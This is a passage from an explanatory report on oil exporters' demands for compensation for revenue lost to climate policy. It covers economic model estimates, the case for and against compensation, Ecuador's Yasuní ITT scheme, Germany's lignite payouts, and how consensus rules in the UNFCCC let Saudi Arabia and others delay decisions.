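It also noted that in every study oil production and revenue kept growing until at least 2020. The "loss" was therefore slower growth. Some years later, the IEA said that under a new climate treaty exporters' revenues from 2008 to 2030 would still be four times those of the previous 23 years, according to The National's *Oil exporters to lose big with climate treaty*. A government that had already planned its spending around the faster growth would still have a problem, even though its revenue would not fall.

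*Developing Country Effects of Kyoto-Type Emissions Restrictions* (Babiker and Jacoby, 1999) estimates the harm to whole economies. It uses a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that divides the world into 25 regions and tracks trade between them, so the results include what exporters pay for imports. In the model, when industrialised countries met their emissions caps without trading permits, the oil price in 2010 was about 15 percent below the baseline. Welfare, which the model measures roughly by consumption, fell by 3.8 percent in the Gulf region and 2.9 percent in Venezuela. It fell by 1.5 percent in the European Union and 0.6 percent in the United States, while India, which imports its oil, gained 0.3 percent.

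These figures leave out the benefits of a safer climate. Even so, they support a central part of the exporters' complaint, that countries without emissions caps could lose more than the countries that had agreed to cut emissions. The IPCC found the same pattern in nearly all the modelling studies it reviewed in 2007.

The loss also depended on how importers cut emissions. European governments already taxed petrol heavily. If industrialised countries added a carbon tax to their existing fuel taxes, the oil price fell by 15 percent, but if they replaced those taxes with a single carbon tax, it fell by only 9 percent. Permit trading among industrialised countries limited the fall to 10 percent, and adding China to the scheme limited it to 5 percent. OPEC therefore had reason to complain that rich countries taxed oil while subsidising coal, which emits more carbon for the same energy.

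### Whether OPEC can protect its revenue by pumping less

Babiker and Jacoby also tested whether OPEC could defend itself by restricting supply, and their result contradicts both OPEC's model and the review by Barnett and colleagues. OPEC members would have had to cut production by around 40 percent to bring the oil price back to its baseline. Producers outside OPEC would have pumped more, importers would have used less, and OPEC's welfare loss would have more than doubled.

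A simple calculation gives the condition for a production cut to pay. OPEC sells whatever the world demands minus what other producers supply. If the price rises by 1 percent, OPEC's sales fall by roughly

(d + (1 − s) × n) / s percent,

where s is OPEC's share of the market, d is the percentage fall in world demand and n is the percentage rise in other producers' output. If the result is below 1, OPEC gains more from the higher price than it loses in sales, and its revenue rises. If it is above 1, revenue falls.

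Suppose that OPEC has 40 percent of the market. If a 1 percent rise in the price reduces world demand by 0.2 percent and raises other producers' output by 0.1 percent, OPEC's sales fall by 0.65 percent, so cutting production increases its revenue. If both responses are 0.5 percent, its sales fall by 2 percent and the cut reduces its revenue. Both responses tend to grow with time, because drivers need years to replace their cars and oil companies need years to open new fields. A cut that increases revenue for the first year or two can therefore reduce total revenue over ten years.

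Exporters could raise the price more easily in the worked example above than in Babiker and Jacoby's model. The price in the example rose by 29 percent when they cut exports by about 5 percent, whereas in the model they needed a 40 percent cut to raise it by about 18 percent. Babiker and Jacoby cautioned that their result depended on how the model represented energy markets and might not hold beyond 2010. But it shows that OPEC might not be able to erase its losses by acting as a cartel.

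In 2000, researchers funded by a Dutch government programme used an IEA forecast as the baseline to estimate OPEC's export revenue in 2010 under three assumptions about its output. *The Impact of the Kyoto Protocol on the Export Revenues of OPEC* (van der Linden, van der Linde and Hoogeveen, 2004) updated the estimate for the Dutch environment ministry. All amounts are in 2000 dollars.

| Scenario for 2010 | Price per barrel | OPEC exports (million barrels a day) | Yearly revenue | Loss |
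|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2000 study | $20 | 44.7 | $327 billion | |
| OPEC cuts output to hold the price | $20 | 37.6 | $275 billion | $52 billion |
| OPEC keeps output at the baseline | $15 | 44.7 | $245 billion | $82 billion |
| OPEC absorbs a third of the fall in demand | $15 | 42.4 | $232 billion | $95 billion |
| Baseline, 2004 update | $21 | 30.7 | $235 billion | |
| OPEC cuts output to hold the price, 2004 update | $21 | 29.0 | $222 billion | $13 billion |

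The researchers chose these prices, which is why OPEC does worst when it absorbs a third of the fall. It sells less oil, but at a price no higher than if it had not cut production at all. The study is useful mainly for showing how much the estimate changes with the assumed response.

The update also shows how much the estimates depend on the baseline. Between the two studies, the forecast of OPEC's 2010 revenue without any climate policy fell by $91 billion, seven times the updated estimate of Kyoto's cost. Forecasters had come to expect slower economic growth in rich countries and more oil production in Russia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and elsewhere. If Saudi Arabia and its partners had secured a compensation fund based on the older forecast, the industrialised countries might have paid them for sales that they would have lost to Russia anyway.

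The estimated loss fell from $52 billion to $13 billion mostly because climate policy had weakened. The American withdrawal reduced the emissions cuts required of the rich countries by 60 percent. Russia and Ukraine had spare permits to sell because their emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry. But the measures then under discussion would take decades to have their full effect, and the same study estimated a loss of $104 billion in 2030, or nearly 18 percent of OPEC's expected revenue.

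### The baseline cannot be observed

Even after a climate policy has taken effect, an exporter cannot know how much revenue it lost, because it knows what it earned but not what it would have earned without the policy.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates OPEC's yearly earnings by valuing its net exports at market prices (*OPEC Revenues Factsheet*, 2023). By its estimates, OPEC earned $970 billion in 2008, the first year of the Kyoto caps (*OPEC Revenues Fact Sheet*, 2009), and $1,026 billion in 2011, a third more than in 2010 (*OPEC Revenues Fact Sheet*, 2012). That puts its 2010 revenue at about $770 billion, or around $600 billion in 2000 dollars.

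The older Dutch baseline for that year, which assumed no climate policy, was $327 billion. Entering the actual revenue in the formula gives a "loss" of about minus $270 billion, an implausible result that would mean the Kyoto Protocol had nearly doubled OPEC's income. The oil market had turned out very differently from the forecast, and OPEC might have earned still more without the protocol.

To measure the protocol's effect, an economist would have to separate it from every other influence on the oil market. Barnett, Dessai and Webber mention technology, structural changes in the economy, swings in growth and policies that governments adopted for other reasons. A French driver may buy a smaller car because of a carbon tax, a recession or a shortage of parking. Babiker and Jacoby's model found substantial losses, but they also doubted that anyone could later separate those losses from the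 general ups and downs of the economy. A country that claimed to have lost chip sales because of a limit on AI would face the same difficulty.

Even short forecasts are unreliable. In November 2008 the EIA expected OPEC to earn $595 billion in 2009, according to beSpacific's *OPEC Revenues Fact Sheet* (2008), a blog's copy of the forecast. By March the EIA had lowered this to $383 billion. In June it expected $530 billion, according to beSpacific's *OPEC Revenues Fact Sheet* (2009). An exporter claiming compensation for that year would have preferred to use the November forecast as the baseline, while the governments paying it would have preferred the March one. The two differed by $212 billion, more than three times the yearly loss that OPEC's model attributed to Kyoto.

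Models also cover some policies much better than others. Cosbey (2011), a trade specialist, told a UN workshop in Bonn that researchers had mostly studied policies such as carbon taxes and emissions caps, and usually modelled them as a tax for simplicity. They had done far less work on efficiency standards, carbon labels and border charges, each of which would need its own method. He questioned whether exact figures were worth the effort, because a rougher analysis would be enough if governments only wanted to discuss how to design policies that do less harm abroad.

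The models make it fairly clear in which direction climate policy moves oil revenue and which countries are most exposed. A government can use that knowledge when choosing between a petrol tax and a carbon tax, but a fund that paid for each lost barrel would need a precise figure, which the models cannot supply.

### Losses under deeper cuts

The Kyoto Protocol required modest emissions cuts from some countries, and oil demand was going to grow even with those cuts. Some economists have found that the largest exporters could gain from policies strict enough to make demand fall, although such policies might be expected to cost exporters far more than Kyoto would.

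Persson, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Major oil exporters may profit rather than lose, in a carbon-constrained world*, argued that a worldwide carbon price would raise the cost of oil's competitors. They expected ordinary crude to run short over time, so that heavy oil and coal-based diesel would set the price of liquid fuel. Producing and burning these fuels emits more carbon than producing and burning ordinary crude, so a carbon price raises their cost more.

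Suppose diesel made from coal costs $60 a barrel and crude costs $20 to produce. Crude can sell for $60, leaving a profit of $40. If a carbon price then adds $40 to the coal diesel and $20 to the crude, buyers will pay up to $100 for either fuel. After the $20 carbon charge and the $20 production cost, the crude producer's profit is $60. But people buy less fuel when it costs more. Persson and his co-authors included these effects in a model of the energy system and found that the present value of OPEC's revenue from conventional oil rose by at most 4 percent.

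Their argument holds only if most countries apply the same carbon price and the alternative to crude is dirtier than crude. Neither condition fits the present well, because governments have adopted very different policies and oil's main competitor in road transport is now the electric car. A carbon price makes electric cars more attractive relative to petrol cars, which lowers the price that oil producers can charge.

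More recent modelling still finds that OPEC could gain, but for a different reason. *Reframing incentives for Climate Policy Action* (Mercure et al., 2021) simulates Europe and East Asia reaching net-zero emissions around the middle of the century while other countries follow existing trends. Oil demand peaks and declines, and the price could stay as low as $35 a barrel for long periods. Many fields in Saudi Arabia and other OPEC countries can produce a barrel for less than $20, while most of the oil left in the United States, Canada and Russia costs between $20 and $80. OPEC can therefore keep producing at prices that drive its competitors out of business.

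The researchers compared two strategies for OPEC. If it kept to quotas and held its share of the shrinking market steady, its members' combined GDP from 2022 to 2036 was $243 billion above the baseline, after discounting later years at 6 percent. If it kept its output up and took its rivals' customers, the gain was $1,182 billion. The high-cost exporters lost $2.6 trillion under the first strategy and $4.0 trillion under the second. Keeping output up was therefore the better strategy for OPEC, whereas OPEC's own model had supported production cuts for the Kyoto period.

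This only partly supports the early optimism. The study measured GDP, and a country that sells more oil at a much lower price can raise its output while its government collects less money. The baseline was also high, since it came from an IEA scenario in which fossil fuel demand keeps growing. The researchers thought this scenario unlikely because solar power and electric cars were already spreading faster than it assumed. In another run, those trends continued without new climate policies and OPEC kept to its quotas. OPEC's GDP then fell $40 billion below the baseline, and an exporter could hardly blame that loss on new climate policies.

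Estimates of an exporter's loss also depend on the type of economic model used, even when the assumptions about oil are the same. In Mercure's model, banks can create credit for wind farms and factories without taking it away from other investment, and spending puts idle workers to use. A large programme of low-carbon investment can therefore make the world economy bigger. Babiker and Jacoby's model limits investment to what people save, which leaves less room for such gains. Economists disagree about which model describes the economy better.

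Al-Sarihi and Soummane, researchers at a Saudi energy institute, reviewed the studies on the Middle East in *Impacts of Global Climate Policies on Middle Eastern Oil Exporters* and also found no consensus on how large the effects would be. They did think that a lasting fall in the oil price could have serious consequences for the region's exporters. Mercure's results suggest that the danger is even greater for exporters whose oil is expensive to produce, and that a good part of that danger would come from OPEC.

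## Whether lost fossil fuel revenue should be compensated

Even an exact figure for an exporter's loss would not settle whether anyone else should pay for it. A baker who loses customers to a new supermarket has no claim on the supermarket. OPEC and Saudi officials need a reason why lost oil sales are different, and their argument has four premises:

1. Developing countries built their economies on selling oil, a lawful product.
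2. Industrialised countries caused most of the warming so far.
3. The climate policies of those countries now impose a loss on oil sellers.
4. Whoever imposes a loss on others should bear it.

Lukman, then OPEC's secretary general, argued much of this case in his COP6 speech of 2000, which Dessai quotes. He said the industrialised nations bore the main responsibility for global warming, so it was up to them "to minimize and finance the negative impact of their response measures". He also called global warming a "purported phenomenon", which weakened his case, because those nations could be responsible for warming only if it was real.

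### Lawful sales and future customers

Few people dispute that the sales were lawful, but a lawful sale entitles the seller to its price and does not oblige the buyer to buy again. If a Dutch commuter switches from a car to a bicycle, nobody owes Kuwait for the petrol no longer bought. It is hard to see why a Dutch petrol tax that encouraged the switch should change that. Similarly, a government that bans asbestos does not normally compensate the foreign mines that supplied it.

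Exporters have a better argument based on reliance, because an oil field takes years to develop and a producer has to invest long before it knows how much its customers will want. At COP9 in 2003, OPEC's secretary general complained that uncertainty was making it hard for the industry to plan its investments. If importers had urged a country to expand production and then abruptly taxed oil out of the market, that country could fairly say the importers had misled it. This mainly supports giving exporters fair warning, though, and they have known since 1992 that governments intended to limit emissions. Dessai adds that Saudi Arabia prolonged the uncertainty by delaying the negotiations.

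### Responsibility for past warming

Mohammad al-Sabban, then Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator, relied on the second premise at COP17 in Durban in 2011. Governments were setting up the Green Climate Fund to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. In an interview with Dow Jones Newswires, reproduced by Energia.gr, he said Saudi Arabia would not contribute, because the industrialised world had caused most of the problem. He also said the country might later draw on the fund to offset oil revenue lost to climate policy.

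He was broadly right about the history, but responsibility for warming is most obviously a reason to pay the people harmed by warming. Oil exporters lose money from the effort to stop it. The argument covers them only if whoever caused a problem should bear the whole cost of solving it, including costs to third parties. Under this rule, the owner of a polluting factory would have to pay for the clean-up and also compensate the company that had been selling the factory coal. Most people would accept the first payment and reject the second, because the coal company profited from the pollution too. Exporters likewise profited from the oil that industrialised countries burned.

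OPEC also restricts supply to support the price of oil, which poor importing countries pay along with rich ones. If a country owes compensation when its policy moves the oil price against another country, then OPEC's members owe compensation too. The US government estimates that they earned just over $1 trillion from oil exports in 2011, the year of al-Sabban's remarks.

Exporters have replied that importing governments also raise the price of fuel by taxing it. At an OPEC summit in Caracas in September 2000, when oil was expensive, Saudi Crown Prince Abdullah offered to supply more of it and asked consuming countries to "share the sacrifice" by cutting fuel taxes, the Mail & Guardian reported. This is a fair answer to European motorists, whose own governments collect the tax, but it doesn't help a poor country that pays more for its oil imports. Exporters can also point to the OPEC Fund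 for International Development, which provided $7.1 billion in aid between 1976 and July 2004. That is about $250 million a year, or roughly a thousandth of what OPEC's members earned from petroleum exports in 2003, although some members also give aid separately.

### Rich and poor exporters

The third premise, that climate policy imposes a loss, has some support from models built outside OPEC. But the same policies slow climate change, which benefits exporters. Dessai argues that for Nigeria, Iran, Indonesia and Algeria, climate damage to farming and other sectors could matter more than lost oil revenue. He points out that agriculture is a large part of their economies. In Nigeria it makes up 37 percent of GDP, compared with 40 percent for oil. These shares are a reason to subtract the benefits of climate policy from the losses before calculating any compensation, though they don't show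 how much either sector would lose.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend when the country that bears the loss is rich. Dessai's figures show how much OPEC's members differed:

| Country | GDP per head, 2003 | Petroleum exports as share of GDP, 2003 | Tonnes of CO2 per head, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $32,945 | 43% | 69.6 |
| Kuwait | $17,942 | 43% | 21.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | $9,327 | 40% | 18.1 |
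| Indonesia | $960 | 5% | 1.3 |
| Iraq | $789 | 38% | 3.3 |
| Nigeria | $448 | 40% | 0.3 |

Qatar and Nigeria depended on oil to about the same degree, but Qatar's income per head was more than 70 times Nigeria's. A fund that compensated countries for lost oil sales would have treated the two alike. The emissions figures also show that al-Sabban's argument about historic responsibility applies far better to Nigeria than to Qatar or his own country.

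Exporters object to the image of OPEC as a rich men's club. *The Role of OPEC in the 21st Century* (Lukman, 2000) described its members as united by being oil-producing developing countries. An OPEC delegate complained to Dessai that others wrongly thought of them as "filthy rich". Even in Saudi Arabia, unemployment was 15 to 20 percent at the time, and the population had tripled since 1976. Iraq's foreign debt was nearly five times its GDP.

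Poverty is a good reason to help Iraq and Nigeria, but an equally good reason to help poor countries that have no oil. OPEC's Caracas declaration, published in Scoop's *OPEC Summit*, called the eradication of poverty an overriding global priority. Aid that followed this principle would go to the poorest people rather than to the countries that lost the most oil sales. A payment to the Nigerian government might also have done little for most Nigerians. Dessai cites a World Bank estimate that about 80 percent of the country's oil and gas revenue went to 1 percent of its people.

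Small island states have a stronger claim than any oil exporter. They contributed very little to climate change, and some could lose much of their land to it. ECO's *Response Measures*, an article in a newsletter that environmental groups publish at the climate talks, said the Saudi idea of compensation was "mostly seen as an insult" to such countries. This is the view of campaigners, not a survey of island governments, but the comparison is hard to answer as long as donors provide less than the islands need, because money spent replacing oil revenue could pay for sea walls instead.

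Compensation could also reward governments for failing to diversify. Indonesia had built a fairly varied economy and would have received little, while a country that had spent its oil money and developed nothing else would have received a lot. Dessai cites the view that OPEC members stayed dependent on oil because of mismanagement, debt and a failure of strategy. He then partly defends them, arguing that having many sources of income is almost the same as being rich, and that oil wealth had brought Iran and Iraq problems that prevented diversification. Iraq had also been through several wars and years of sanctions. The defence is much weaker for Kuwait, which had the money to invest in other industries.

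Importers might also support a fragile oil exporter for a more practical reason, to avoid a crisis, whether or not they owed it anything. The Baker Institute's *Climate Strategy for Producer Countries* reports that some observers fear climate policy could leave oil states without enough revenue to keep public order, as happened in Venezuela when its oil production collapsed. The institute notes that domestic policy caused Venezuela's collapse.

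### Lost sales, diversification and unused reserves

Al-Sabban spoke of using the Green Climate Fund both to help the Saudi economy adapt and to offset lost revenue. Help with adapting, compensation for lost revenue, and payment for leaving oil in the ground are three different things.

A payment for lost sales replaces an exporter's income but requires nothing in return. Under the fund proposed in 1997, Kuwait could have collected the money and kept opposing climate policy.

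Aid for diversification pays for specific projects, such as a port or a training college, at a price donors can agree in advance, so nobody has to estimate lost sales. But donors still have to explain why they are giving the money to an oil exporter and not to a poorer country. At COP9, the European Union refused to finance diversification, arguing that some member states' laws prohibited it.

A government that pays a country to leave a particular oil field untouched gets something in return, because that field's carbon stays underground. But it is hard to make sure the carbon stays there. Other producers may also pump more to fill the gap, in which case the world's emissions would fall by less than burning the field's oil would have released.

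### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

Ecuador made such an offer in 2007, the year it rejoined OPEC. Three oil fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT), lie under Yasuní National Park, one of the world's most species-rich forests. They held an estimated 846 million barrels, according to UNDP's *Ecuador signs historic Yasuni ITT trust fund agreement*. Ecuador valued the income from them at $7.2 billion and promised never to drill if other countries contributed half of that, $3.6 billion, by 2023.

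President Rafael Correa said he was asking for "co-responsibility", not charity. The loss would be voluntary rather than imposed by importers, and Ecuador offered to bear half of it for everyone's benefit. It expected to keep 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, so the price came to about $9 a tonne, assuming that no other producer replaced the oil.

The terms addressed some of the donors' likely worries. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) held the money. UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013) describes an oversight committee of three Ecuadorian ministers, two representatives of donor governments and one representative of the indigenous Huaorani people. The fund could pay only for projects such as renewable energy, conservation and social programmes. Donors who gave more than $50,000 received certificates guaranteeing repayment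 if Ecuador drilled.

Ecuador received very little of the money it sought. Martinez-Alier, Bassey and Bond (2013) put the amount due in the first three years at about $1 billion. By the end of 2012, the UNDP fund had received $6.5 million, including $250,000 from Ecuador. The first project the committee conditionally approved, a small hydroelectric plant, would have cost $8.7 million, more than the fund had left. Italy had promised about $44 million in debt cancellation but had delivered only a first instalment. When Correa ended the scheme in August 2013, it had raised $13.3 million in two trusts, or 0.37 percent of the target, according to Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $50,000* (2013).

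Germany could have gone first, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, rejected the idea of "paying for omission". Schwan's *Fordern, nicht fördern* reported that he instead offered €24.5 million in ordinary aid for the park. Norway, which had grown rich on oil, also refused. Ute Koczy, a Green member of the German parliament, told Jungle World that the scheme had needed a government willing to go first. Each government had an incentive to wait, since it would benefit from the oil being left unburned whether or not it paid.

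Donors also had reason to doubt Ecuador. *Ecuador Approves Yasuni National Park Oil Drilling in Amazon Rainforest* (Watts, 2013) reported that the state oil company was already developing the neighbouring block and that the government had borrowed heavily from China against future oil sales. Some critics called the offer extortion. Alberto Acosta, the former energy minister who drew up the plan, had predicted months earlier that Correa would drop it and blame the rich countries. But those countries had paid so little that it is impossible to know whether Ecuador would have kept its promise.

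The certificates protected the donors' money better than the forest. The fund's balance fell from $7.7 million to $1.3 million during 2014, according to UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*, probably because donors took their money back. Ecuador later produced oil from the fields. In August 2023 Ecuadorians voted to stop all drilling there, without any payment from abroad, according to JURIST's *Ecuador failing to protect Indigenous groups from oil drilling pollution, HRW says* (2026). Two years after the vote, the German newspaper taz reported that the government had not carried out the decision.

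### Germany's payments to lignite companies

A later German government did agree to pay companies in Germany for giving up fossil fuels. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal-fired electricity by 2038. The government promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, the two main companies that mine and burn lignite, a soft brown coal.

Germany had considered closing the plants without compensation. It told the European Commission, which polices state subsidies in the EU, that this would have interfered more strongly with the companies' property rights, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). The government had just been through an expensive dispute over nuclear power. Germany's Constitutional Court had found the law on closing nuclear plants partly unconstitutional because it lacked adequate compensation. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the nuclear operators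 €2.4 billion, according to Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case*. The lignite contract included a clause against litigation, so the payment also protected the government from lawsuits.

Germany, like the oil economists, had to estimate lost earnings, in this case what RWE would have earned without the law. It first assumed that the lignite installations could have run for another 48 to 70 years, which the Commission doubted. Its second estimate, in December 2022, counted only profits lost before the end of 2026 and within three years after a plant's scheduled closure. It used the prices at which traders were already buying electricity and emission permits for those years. On this basis, eight RWE units would have earned profits with a present value of €2.2 billion, compared with €1.7 billion for the compensation.

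This method is more careful than any that exporters proposed in the climate talks, but the government had fixed the sum two years before making the calculation. Some of the prices also came from autumn 2022, when the war in Ukraine had made electricity extremely expensive. The method would be hard to apply to oil in any case. A closed power plant sells nothing, and its capacity shows roughly what it could have sold, but a country that exports 5 percent less oil cannot show which barrels it lost to a carbon tax.

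Germany did not compensate companies for every kind of climate policy. It paid RWE because it had ordered the company to shut working plants, but the calculation treated emission permits as an ordinary cost, so RWE received nothing for profits lost to the carbon price. Owners of hard coal plants had to compete in auctions for closure payments, and from 2027 the law allows the state to close the remaining plants without paying. Oil exporters complain mostly about taxes and standards that reduce demand, and German companies do not generally receive compensation for those.

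Under the deal, RWE had closed six units by the end of 2022. In October 2022 it agreed to close its three newest large units in 2030 instead of 2038 for the same €2.6 billion, partly because it would earn more from two older units that Germany kept open during the energy crisis. LEAG's plants will close between 2028 and 2038, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. About €1.2 billion of LEAG's compensation is for workers and mine restoration. World-Energy reported that the other €550 million is for lost profits and depends on market conditions. The Commission cleared LEAG's payment only in November 2025, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025).

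The German companies got their money mainly because they could have sued the government for taking away the use of their property, in courts that could make it pay. The government could also raise the whole sum from its own taxpayers and enforce the closures. Ecuador had no legal claim on Norway or Germany, and the donors could not have stopped a future Ecuadorian president from drilling. OPEC's members were in a weaker position than Ecuador because they wanted money from foreign governments that had taken none of their oil, and they did not offer to leave any in the ground.

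### Alternatives to cash

Importers could reduce exporters' losses without paying them. Barnett and colleagues identified six ways to do this, which Dessai lists in his report:

- ending subsidies for coal production and removing taxes on oil
- taxing fuels by their carbon content
- discouraging fossil fuel production in industrialised countries
- abandoning nuclear power
- helping exporters diversify
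- making more use of forests and soils to absorb carbon

Ending coal subsidies is the easiest of these to defend, since it would cut emissions and save public money while making oil more competitive. A tax based on carbon content would have a similar effect, though it would favour natural gas even more than oil. Many OPEC members have large gas reserves. Babiker, Reilly and Jacoby (2000) found in *The Kyoto Protocol and Developing Countries* that removing existing fuel taxes and subsidies, together with international permit trading, would greatly reduce the harm to developing countries. Saudi Arabia made the same complaint outside the climate talks, in a 2002 submission to the World Trade Organization on energy taxes and subsidies in rich countries.

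But exporters also want lower taxes on oil, which would encourage people to drive more. Petrol taxes pay for public services and discourage traffic as well as emissions, so a finance minister would be reluctant to cut them. Abandoning nuclear power would be worse for the climate. It would also do little for oil exporters, because most industrialised countries generate very little electricity from oil, and coal or gas would replace much of the lost nuclear output.

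Credits for the carbon that forests and soils absorb help oil exporters because they let a country burn more fuel under the same emissions cap. The Marrakech rules of 2001 already gave industrialised countries considerable credits of this kind, although scientists disputed how much they should count.

Discouraging production in rich countries would help both the exporters and the climate. If Norway or the United States pumped less, the oil price would rise, people would burn somewhat less, and OPEC would sell more at a better price. The cost would fall on Norwegian and American oil companies, their workers and everyone who buys fuel. Barnett and colleagues thought rich countries would find the six measures easier to accept than compensation, but this measure would require them to shrink their own oil industries to benefit their competitors.

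## How consensus rules let a few states block decisions

Oil exporters never got the compensation fund they asked for, but they have had far more success in slowing decisions that would cost them revenue. Much of that success comes from the UNFCCC's procedure. Its parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they adopt almost everything by consensus, and a few governments can stop a decision that more than a hundred others want.

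### Why the climate talks have no voting rule

Most UN bodies try to reach consensus and vote if they fail. Governments considered the same arrangement for the climate talks in the early 1990s, but Saudi Arabia and its OPEC allies rejected any majority rule, whether two-thirds or three-quarters, and insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions. Depledge and colleagues hold Saudi Arabia largely responsible for the lack of a majority voting rule.

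The dispute is over draft Rule 42 of the conference's rules of procedure, which countries have still not agreed on. One version would let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance once efforts at consensus had failed. Another would keep consensus for most of them. OPEC members disliked votes, and industrialised countries also wanted to keep consensus for decisions about money, because the G77 and China have about two-thirds of the votes and could have decided how much industrialised countries had to pay.

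The treaty makes this deadlock hard to break. Article 7 requires the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any government that prefers consensus can veto a rule allowing majority votes. At every conference since the mid-1990s, the parties have applied the draft rules, except Rule 42 on voting, without adopting them.

Consensus is less strict than unanimity. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent while it passes and explain its reservations afterwards, and the chair decides whether an objection is serious enough to stop the decision. No written rule sets how many countries must object to block a decision, but according to Depledge and colleagues, two or three may be enough in practice. A country objecting alone is more likely to be overruled, as Bolivia was in 2010.

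### What an objection does

A conference starts by adopting its agenda, and an objection at that point can keep a subject out of the talks. Before COP30 opened in Belém in 2025, groups and countries proposed adding eight items to an already full agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). When parties disagree about a new item, the president usually starts work on the rest of the agenda and holds separate consultations on the disputed item, where delegates spend hours debating whether to discuss it.

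In the small negotiating groups, if one state objects to a phrase, it stays in brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. The two officials who chair a group cannot remove the brackets by a vote, but they can offer other wording, drop the sentence, or report that the group has failed to agree.

In the closing plenary, the president presents each text, looks for objections and brings down the gavel. At COP30, Panama, Uruguay and several other countries protested that the president, André Corrêa do Lago, had gavelled through a decision on the global goal on adaptation without letting them speak. The session stopped for more than an hour. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), Corrêa do Lago then told delegates that the secretariat had confirmed the adoption and that they could continue discussing the subject in June.

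If an objection stands, draft Rule 16 usually applies. Any item the parties have not finished goes automatically onto the next session's agenda, unless they decide otherwise. This happened to the adaptation goal in June 2026. The G77 and China wanted part of the work to ensure access to finance from rich countries, while Canada, Japan, the UK and the EU argued that finance belonged under other agenda items. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that the parties passed the subject to COP31 without agreed text. They adopted a decision on it there.

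The objectors in that case were rich countries that did not want to discuss money, so the rules do not help only oil exporters. They help any government that prefers no decision, because Rule 16 gives it a delay without its having to win an argument. Governments that want action have to persuade nearly everyone, and if they fail, they lose six months or a year and may have to start drafting again from the beginning.

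### Objections, refusals and repetition

Saudi delegates have objected at every stage of this process. Depledge and colleagues describe them protesting that a meeting is running late or clashes with another, that a translation is missing, or that a subject is not on the agenda. When the pandemic stopped travel in 2020, Saudi delegates were among the first to rule out negotiating online.

Some of these complaints are reasonable. A delegation of three cannot attend four meetings at once, and a delegate who works in French cannot easily negotiate over an English draft. Small countries often have these problems, but Depledge and colleagues think that Saudi Arabia raises them opportunistically, and that speaking up for small delegations also earns it support within the G77.

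Delegates can also challenge whether the parties may negotiate from a text at all. At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the British presidency drafted a "cover decision", the political statement that sums up a conference. Saudi Arabia argued that the parties could not discuss it because it was not on the agenda. The challenge failed, and the decision mentioned fossil fuels.

Sometimes a delegation refuses to negotiate. In Bonn in June 2019, many vulnerable countries wanted to discuss what a recent scientific report on 1.5°C of warming meant for policy. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, attended the session and wrote that Saudi Arabia had blocked any substantive discussion (Common Dreams, 2019). Observers said that on other occasions Saudi negotiators rejected a whole text without giving a reason, or blocked an item and left the room. In 30 years, the climate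 talks have made almost no progress on international aviation and shipping, which both burn a lot of oil. Saudi Arabia has objected to letting the UN's aviation and shipping agencies speak at the talks.

Repetition is less dramatic but takes up a lot of time. When governments met in spring 2022 to approve a summary of the scientific evidence on cutting emissions, Saudi delegates spoke 145 times. They have also raised response measures under as many agenda items as possible and refused to let other subjects advance unless response measures did too.

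### Counting obstruction

A government that objects is not necessarily obstructing. Depledge's *Striving for No* (2008) defined systematic obstructionism as "the sustained and aggressive use of obstructionist tactics over time", directed at the negotiations in general rather than at one or two issues. Poland's wish to delete the compensation paragraph at Kyoto would not meet this definition, because it concerned a single paragraph. The Saudi record easily meets it on duration and breadth. The definition's main weakness is that an observer must first decide which objections are obstructionist, and a delegate who wants a fair procedure may use the same words as one who wants to waste time.

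In *Where You Stand Depends on What You Sell*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, Flisnes (2019) used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on open meetings between 2012 and 2018 to sort Saudi conduct by tactic. He found 45 acts of obstruction. In most of them, Saudi delegates held up a subject they cared less about to gain leverage on another, postponed discussion, raised procedural objections, or repeated the same point across the talks.

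That is six or seven acts a year, which seems low for one of the most active delegations. Depledge and colleagues think the true number is far higher, since Flisnes could not count closed meetings or statements Saudi Arabia made through groups such as the Arab Group. The total also gives every act equal weight, though Flisnes pointed out that repeating a demand may only slow the talks and annoy people, while refusing to negotiate can stop them. To establish whether Saudi Arabia obstructs more than India or the United States, someone would have to count their acts in the same way.

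Allan and Bhandary's *What's on the agenda?* (2022) uses a less subjective measure, based on the agendas of the climate talks since 1995. Depledge and colleagues cite its finding that response measures were the fourth most discussed substantive issue, ahead of technology, adaptation and science. Few governments outside OPEC would have ranked the subject so high in the 1990s. But the finding reflects only how often the subject came up, and it includes years when worries about jobs and border charges drew in countries with no oil to sell.

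Procedural fights have spread well beyond the oil exporters. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysis of COP30 found that finger-pointing, points of order and debates over how to negotiate were increasingly harming the talks. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation* reports that the analysts blamed a growing emphasis on national sovereignty and a fear of rules imposed from above.

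### Disputes over climate science

Governments also need consensus to approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. Scientists write the reports, but government delegates go through each summary line by line, so a few states can hold up wording on climate science much as they can hold up wording on coal.

In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia, with support from American lobbyists, tried to block a statement that people were already changing the climate. Chemnick (2018), in *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years*, recounts that Benjamin Santer, an American climate researcher who had led the work on that question, quarrelled with a diplomat. Saudi delegates skipped some of the small meetings held to settle the wording. The other governments did not give in, and the summary concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

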